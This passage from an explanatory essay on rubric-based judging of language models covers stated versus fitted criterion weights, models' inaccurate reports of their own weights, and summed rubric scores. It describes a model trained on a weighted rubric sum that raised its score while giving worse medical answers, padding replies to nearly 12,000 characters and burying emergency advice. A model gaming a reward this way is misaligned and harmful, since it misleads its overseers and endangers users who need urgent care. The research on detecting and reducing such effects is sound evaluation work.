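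*From Structure to Validity* found no consistent gain from changing the weights, but it started from a different baseline, in which a model had already scored each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. Adding the adjustment for overlapping criteria lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and raised it from 73.0% to 73.3% with the other. The paper didn't test equal weights, so its results don't show whether the importance scores helped.

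The two studies are therefore compatible. Carefully collected weights can improve on equal weights by two or three points, and adjusting weights further when they already reflect importance may add nothing. Neither study shows that a model's weights are right for a specialised subject. *Not All Criteria Matter* warns that a model may lack the medical knowledge to identify which criteria matter, and suggests using experts' comparisons in medicine.

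### Whether people know their own weights

We can treat the weights a judge gives us as a proposal about what should count, which we can argue with, or as a description of how she actually judges. The description may be wrong, so researchers check it by comparing her stated weights with the weights fitted to her verdicts.

Psychologists have done this for more than fifty years. Chen and colleagues sum up the older work, including a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, as showing that stated and fitted weights match only partly. That review found that people tend to overestimate how much they rely on minor criteria, when two or three criteria would predict most of their verdicts. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people can't observe what causes their judgements and instead report a plausible theory, which sometimes happens to be true. In a 2005 study by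 Petter Johansson and others, people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made.

But how much insight people seem to have depends on the test. Even when people can't state their weights as numbers, they can often recognise their own fitted weights among other people's, as in the study of job offers that Doherty and colleagues describe.

Chen and colleagues add that the match may also be poor because researchers are measuring the wrong thing. In their data, 1,396 people said how much seven qualities mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each question, so Chen and colleagues could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same question.

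The researchers first measured the qualities from the text. For factual answers, they counted numbers and capitalised words. People who said a quality was more important to them gave its text measure hardly any more weight, with an average difference of 0.09 rating points (standard error 0.08). The researchers then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. Stated priorities now made an average difference of 0.93 points. For example, people who cared relatively more about creativity gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality.

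So people know something about what they value, but only in terms such as "creative" and "factual". They say much less about the concrete features that affect their ratings. Length had the strongest effect of these features, though the survey didn't include it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.6 more points.

More specific statements worked better. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their other conversations, so it may be more useful to ask "Was this too long?" than "How important is helpfulness?" But no personal information helped much in predicting someone's choices. The largest gain was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better formula fitted to everybody's ratings.

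### Whether models know their own weights

Researchers can train a language model to use particular weights, then check whether it reports them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options of the same kind, such as two flats or two refrigerators, that differed on five attributes. They gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so one might prefer small flats with low ceilings. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

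After training, the models made new choices for each character, and weights fitted to those choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the fitted weights. Before training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most people like in a flat.

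A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, which is too little to rely on for any one criterion. But when Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had installed. If we plan to use a judge for a long time, we could fit its weights on some tasks and train it to report them on others.

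Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested eight more recent model versions without installing any weights. The models chose, for example, between two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. A weighted sum fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The attribute the models named as most important to each choice matched the formula's answer only 61.0% of the time.

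The attribute that matters most to a choice can differ from the one with the largest weight, because the formula multiplies each weight by the difference between the options. A large difference in durability can therefore count for more than a small one in safety, even if safety has the larger weight. Two attributes often contribute almost equally, and then it means little if the model names the one the formula ranks second. The model's answer differed from the formula's 42% of the time in the quarter of choices where the top two contributions were closest, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

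Freedman and Toni took 314 choices where the model and the formula disagreed about which attribute mattered, and removed one attribute from the question to test which was right. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The formula was the better guide, but the model's explanation was often partly true. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging.

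In credit decisions, the difference between stated and fitted weights could matter in law. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, had five models judge applicants from a set of German bank records and label how important each fact was. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. According to the fitted weights, however, the models on average relied on it less than the bank had. An auditor who read only the labels would conclude that the model relied heavily on a protected characteristic.

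The contrast is less clear for Claude alone. Before Claude saw the bank's policy, foreign-worker status made up 0.15 of its fitted weights by the study's measure, slightly more than the bank's 0.13. The figure fell to 0.03 after Claude saw the policy. The models were also bad at the task, with accuracies of 44% to 54% where guessing would give 50%. That doesn't invalidate the fitted weights, because a formula could still separate each model's approvals from its rejections very well, even though many of those decisions were wrong.

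### When to ask and when to fit

Fitted weights are better than stated weights for describing or predicting a judge, as long as there are enough verdicts to fit them. Neither people nor models report their own weights accurately, and both may leave out a factor as influential as length.

If the aim is to decide what should count, asking experts or models for the weights has advantages that more data won't remove. The German bank's records contain the bank's prejudices, and so would weights fitted to those records. Experts can also weight failures that are too rare to estimate from ratings, such as leaving out urgent hospital advice. When there are no ratings, the choice is between stated weights and equal ones.

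The lupus criteria suggest a sensible way to combine the two. Experts chose the list, the gate and the first set of points, data on one group of patients improved the points, and another group tested them. We can do the middle step with a small change to ridge regression, which penalises each weight's distance from the stated weight instead of from zero:

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared distances from the stated weights)

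Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression on the five answers gave correctness a weight of 1.5 and clarity a weight of −0.5. If an expert had said 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty with λ = 20 would change the weights to 0.77 and 0.23. With 500 answers in the same pattern, the same penalty would leave the weights close to 1.5 and −0.5. The expert's opinion therefore has the most effect when there is little data.

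Fitted weights can also go into the instructions for a judge. Weller and Barkett fitted weights to 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and told ten models which facts had been strong, moderate or weak indicators. They measured the match between a model's weights and the court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same proportions). GPT-5.4-nano's score rose from −0.21 to 0.70, while models that already matched the court well barely changed. When given the bank's policy, the models gave more weight to facts such as the length of the loan, but not to sex or foreign-worker status.

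When stated and fitted weights disagree, the most informative test is to have the expert compare two answers that the two sets of weights rank differently. Suppose she says that correctness and clarity matter equally, but her verdicts imply weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Answer A scores 8 for correctness and 4 for clarity, and B scores 5 and 8. B wins by 6.5 to 6 under her stated weights, and A wins by 7.2 to 5.6 under her fitted weights. If she prefers A, she should probably change her stated weights. If she prefers B and thinks her earlier verdicts were careless, the stated weights are the better measure of quality, though the fitted weights are still the better predictor of her verdicts when she is busy.

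## Replacing an overall judgement with the sum

Once we have criteria and weights, we can use the weighted totals instead of asking for overall verdicts, whether to mark existing answers or to train a model.

### The case for the sum

A total is easier to check than an overall mark. If an answer's total is 7 out of 10 because the judge found no warning about side effects, the author can point to the warning and appeal, whereas an overall mark of 7 gives her nothing specific to dispute. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics for language models, similarly argues that a single score comes without reasons and doesn't help developers find particular faults. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, adds that combining many considerations into one number requires a strong judge and makes the result harder to reproduce.

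Adding scores can also cancel out some of the raters' errors. Suppose two raters score essays on four criteria, and on each criterion half the variance in a rater's scores comes from the essays and half from random errors. The two raters' scores on any one criterion then correlate at 0.5. If the essays' true scores on different criteria also correlate at 0.5, the raters' totals correlate at 10/14, or 0.71. If the true scores are uncorrelated, the totals correlate at only 0.5, so adding doesn't help.

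*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that human raters scoring students' written answers in economics and medicine often agreed better on the summed score than on the individual criteria. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of 31 economics criteria and 32 of 72 medical ones.

However, better agreement among judges doesn't necessarily mean better marks. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model split rubrics into smaller criteria and reworded parts of them to reduce disagreement among five judges. The judges then agreed more with each other, but not more with people.

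### Marking answers that already exist

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models agree better with people when the models score separate criteria instead of giving one overall mark. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B judged three sets of school essays and a set of chatbot answers to detailed instructions. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

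GPT-4o did not consistently agree with people more closely on separate criteria than on the overall mark. On one set of essays, agreement was higher for four of the five criteria (0.45 to 0.50) than for the overall mark (0.44). On the other two sets, agreement was higher for the overall mark than for any criterion GPT-4o scored in a separate request.

These figures compare people and models on the same kind of score. To see whether criteria can replace an overall mark, we need to compare the models' criterion scores with people's overall marks. The table does this, using versions of both methods that gave the judge three examples:

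| Agreement with people's overall marks | GPT-4o, overall mark | GPT-4o, criteria combined | Llama, overall mark | Llama, criteria combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Essays about a story | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Essays about an excerpt | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Following instructions | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

Huynh and colleagues combined the essays' scores without adding them. They ranked one essay above another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Suppose one persuasive essay gets 5 for ideas, organisation, word choice and sentence fluency but 3 for conventions such as spelling, while another gets 3 for the first four and 4 for conventions. The totals are 23 and 16, but the rule can't rank the essays because the second scores higher on conventions.

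In this example, spelling blocks the decision, even though the people who gave the overall marks were told to ignore spelling and grammar. The models' scores were probability-weighted averages, so a difference between 4.00 and 4.01 on one criterion could also block a decision. Huynh and colleagues chose the rule because the criteria didn't fully match the instructions for the overall marks, and they describe its results as a lower bound on agreement. The rule still nearly matched the overall marks in most of the essay comparisons, so an ordinary sum might have done better.

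That explanation doesn't apply to the instruction-following answers. For these, the researchers used the share of yes/no questions that an answer passed, which is a sum with equal weights, and the overall marks were clearly better. Huynh and colleagues suggest that equal weights may be the problem, since some instructions matter more than others. Even the human experts' own yes/no answers agreed with their overall marks at only 0.53.

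When GPT-4o, acting as the judge, answered all the yes/no questions in one request instead of separately, its agreement with people on those questions fell from 0.46 to 0.17, and its replies were heavily skewed towards "yes".

Splitting up a judgement can also hide what is missing from an answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges compare answers with a reference text. Some answers were correct but contained only half of the reference's information, and the judges were supposed to label these as partly supported. GPT-4.1 did so 16% of the time when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, 46.5% of the time with a single overall rubric, and 87% of the time when it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer.

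Zhang split texts into claims, but a rubric, which splits quality into criteria, can fail in the same way. An answer can pass every check on what it contains and still leave out the most important thing if the rubric has no criterion for it.

### Adding the criteria or reading them all

The comparison is fairer when the judge has the same rubric in both cases. Gunjal and colleagues did this while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. In one version the judge checked each criterion and a program calculated the weighted sum, while in another the judge read all the criteria and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

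| Score used in training | HealthBench (medical) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics written by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Overall mark, same rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics written by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Overall mark, same rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Models trained on overall marks did better with both sets of rubrics, even on HealthBench, which itself adds up points. The science results are less certain, because the scores varied by about 2 to 5 points when the researchers repeated the evaluation.

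Gunjal and colleagues conclude that the judge balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights do. But the judge may also do better because a mark from 1 to 10 can distinguish an answer that barely meets a criterion from one that meets it well, which a pass or fail can't. The mark can also reflect faults that aren't on the list. The weights in the rubric seem to have made little difference to the overall marks, since removing them in a related experiment changed the HealthBench score only from 37.2 to 37.6.

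The rubric helped even though nobody added up the scores. When a weaker judge, Qwen-7B, gave the overall marks during training, the trained model scored 26.7 with rubrics and 22.0 without them. Some of the advantages people claim for sums may therefore come from writing the criteria down.

### A model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examined how training a model on a weighted sum affects its medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on health questions with about 30 criteria each, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each particular conversation, which are similar to the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. One example is whether the answer tells the user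 clearly enough to seek emergency care.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers grew from about 3,000 to nearly 12,000 characters. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that a wordy answer should not obscure an emergency referral.

When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps. It also fell for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

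The result also held without the physicians' list. Two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without being shown a rubric or told which model wrote each answer. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%.

The measured damage depends on the judge. The scores above came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians almost as much as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure of classification accuracy). With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8, and coverage rose much more. A developer who tested the model with such a judge could easily have underestimated the problem.

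### Why the sum rewards the wrong changes

Let p₁ be the probability that the model's answer meets the first criterion, p₂ the probability that it meets the second, and so on. If all the criteria have positive weights, the expected score is

(w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Raising any one probability by 0.1 therefore adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight to the sum, no matter how hard the improvement is or what else the answer contains.

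The rubric for a baby with a fever and a stiff neck gives 5 points for sending the parent to hospital and 1 point for each of ten smaller things. If the model gives the hospital advice half the time and includes each smaller item 30% of the time, its expected score is (2.5 + 3)/15, or 0.37. Learning to recognise a few more emergencies, so that it gives the hospital advice 60% of the time, would add 0.03. Learning instead to include each smaller item 90% of the time would add 0.40, and probably takes much less medical skill. The sum also subtracts nothing for the paragraphs a parent has to read before reaching the hospital advice.

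The researchers call this an argument about the score, not a proof that training will find the easiest points. But it fits their test on edited answers, in which naming a relevant item raised the score more than deleting the key advice lowered it.

### What reduced the damage

To find the cause, the researchers kept the training questions the same and changed the scoring in several ways:

| Score used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
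|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a strong penalty for changing the model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
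| Weighted sum with one extra criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one mark on the whole list recovered nearly 40%, as much as the researchers' method of rewriting the groups and adding failure clauses. All three methods gave higher coverage than the weighted sum.

Length alone doesn't explain the decline, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The researchers also changed the weights by tripling those of critical criteria, giving no points for formatting or duplicates, and penalising unnecessary tests, but this didn't help either. The strong penalty for changing the model preserved most of its appropriateness mainly by preventing it from learning much.

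The last row casts some doubt on the researchers' conclusion that the damage came from how the criteria were combined. The extra criterion was whether the answer dealt with the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. Adding it to an ordinary weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as many as the 8.9 from grouping, so a missing criterion may have caused part of the damage. The researchers don't count this as a solution because the extra criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' test, and the training judge applied it badly. But it worked well with the other changes, and appropriateness reached 43.1 with the rewritten groups and 44.1 with one overall mark.

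Even with the researchers' own method, the model scores 17 points lower on appropriateness than it did before training. The method still sums the groups' scores, so the model can still score higher by writing more, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. The researchers call the drop a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the rubrics' criteria. When two judges compared the answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred the trained model's answers and GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's.

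Training the model to imitate example answers from the same collection instead raised appropriateness to 66.3, and the model's HealthBench score was about the same as with the rewritten groups. Each example was the best of six answers by rubric score, so using the score to choose among existing answers did not cause the same harm as training a model to maximise it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the score was used, because the model also learned from whatever else was good about the examples. Imitation also made the model worse in other areas, including a fall of 5.7 points on a medical exam.

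### Where answers got better or fell less

The researchers repeated the training for science, general dialogue and creative or practical writing. To compare all four areas, including medicine, they scored appropriateness on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids unnecessary material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The medical figures therefore differ from those above.

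| Area | Untrained model | Change after training on the sum | Change with rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Only writing improved, and the researchers don't know why. The areas differed partly because their criteria reward different things. In medicine, naming a listed item without analysing it earned about a third as much as adding a relevant but unrequested passage. In science, naming earned nothing, because many criteria required a derivation. But the science rubrics still rewarded extra material, and the answers became less focused.

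This measure of appropriateness is an average of four criteria, and overall verdicts don't always agree with it. On the science questions that the judges compared without a rubric, appropriateness fell by 12 to 13 points, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. Their completeness, which isn't one of the four criteria, apparently outweighed their length in its verdicts. GPT-5.6-luna mostly preferred the untrained model. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model more often than not. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest in medicine, where the untrained model scored better than the one trained on the sum on both the physicians' criteria and the four general criteria, and both judges preferred it overall.

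### Equal weights with unequal effects

The expected score above assumes that the judge always recognises whether an answer meets a criterion. Real judges make mistakes, so a criterion's influence also depends on the gap between the judge's scores for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. Fan and colleagues call this gap the criterion's "reward gain".

Criteria can have unequal gains even if the judge gives only passes and fails. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the answers that mention fluids and 5% of those that don't. On a second criterion, whether the advice is urgent enough, the judge passes 70% of the answers that meet it and 40% of those that don't. The gains are 0.9 and 0.3, so with equal weights, mentioning fluids has three times as much effect on the expected total as sufficient urgency. A rubric can therefore favour whatever is easiest to recognise, even if its author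 gave every criterion the same weight.

Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' totals into three parts:

difference = effect of meeting more criteria + effect of unequal gains + random error

Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 5 and 5, and the score is the average over the three. Answer A meets the second and third criteria, and answer B meets only the first. If every criterion had the average gain of 10, A would lead by 10/3, or about 3.3 points. But the unequal gains shift the difference by 6.7 points in B's favor, so A trails by 3.3 points.

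Unequal gains can also help the better answer when it meets the criteria with the larger gains. With Mistral-7B as judge, the totals ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better answer and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

Limiting extreme scores worked better than giving every criterion the same gain. For each group of answers, Fan and colleagues divided all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster. They then raised any score below the low cluster's median to that median, and lowered any score above the high cluster's median to that one. In the example, if this limits the difference on any criterion to 8 points, the first answer leads by (5 + 5 − 8)/3, or 0.7. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly rose from 37.0% to 42.1% on the harder of two datasets. When they trained a model on writing tasks,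 its benchmark score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the ordinary sum and to 52.2 with the limited scores.

These ranking tests define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. They measure how well the total of a judge's imperfect scores recovers that count, not whether counting criteria is a good way to measure quality.

### Scoring first and judging afterwards

A developer doesn't have to choose between criterion scores and an overall verdict. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, who study business decisions, proposed a way to use both in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They wrote it for executives facing choices such as whether to buy another company:

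1. Choose the criteria before studying the case.
2. Score each criterion separately, using the evidence for that criterion.
3. Look at all the scores together, and only then make an overall judgement.

The final judgement doesn't have to follow a formula. Delaying it is meant to keep an early impression from influencing the scores. For the same reason, the language-model judges in the main tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) consider one criterion at a time.

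Kahneman had tried something similar in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for recruits. Interviewers rated six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall rating. The total of the six ratings predicted soldiers' later performance better than the old interviews had, and the overall rating did about as well as the total.

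Yu and Kuncel's results are less encouraging. Their psychologists also rated separate qualities first, but their overall ratings did no better than randomly weighted sums. The psychologists may have formed an overall impression before scoring anything. Even so, an overall judgement made after the scores should be used only if it has been shown to do better than the plain total.

With a language-model judge, we could send a separate request for each criterion, then a final request that includes the answer and all the scores. This last request would ask for an overall mark and a reason if it differs much from the total. Existing experiments test only parts of this procedure. Gunjal and colleagues' judge read the criteria but didn't score them first. Feuer and colleagues' judges scored five criteria before giving a verdict, but in the same response. A proper test would check whether the final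 mark or the total agrees better with held-out human ratings.

Keeping both numbers also helps to find faults in the rubric. Suppose the dangerous answer about the baby gets 10 points out of 15, but the judge's overall mark is 1 out of 10. A doctor who looks into the disagreement will see that the hospital advice is missing and can make that advice a gate, so the next such answer gets a low total without another review. If she instead finds that the overall mark was wrong, she can use the criterion scores as specific evidence for overruling it.

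An overall mark is not a sufficient safeguard in training either. The medical model trained on one mark for the whole list still fell from 54.1 to 36.7 on appropriateness, and its answers averaged 10,700 characters. It would be safer to pause training at intervals and have physicians, or a judge from a different model family, compare the new answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric. In the medical experiment, the first check should have come well before step 50.
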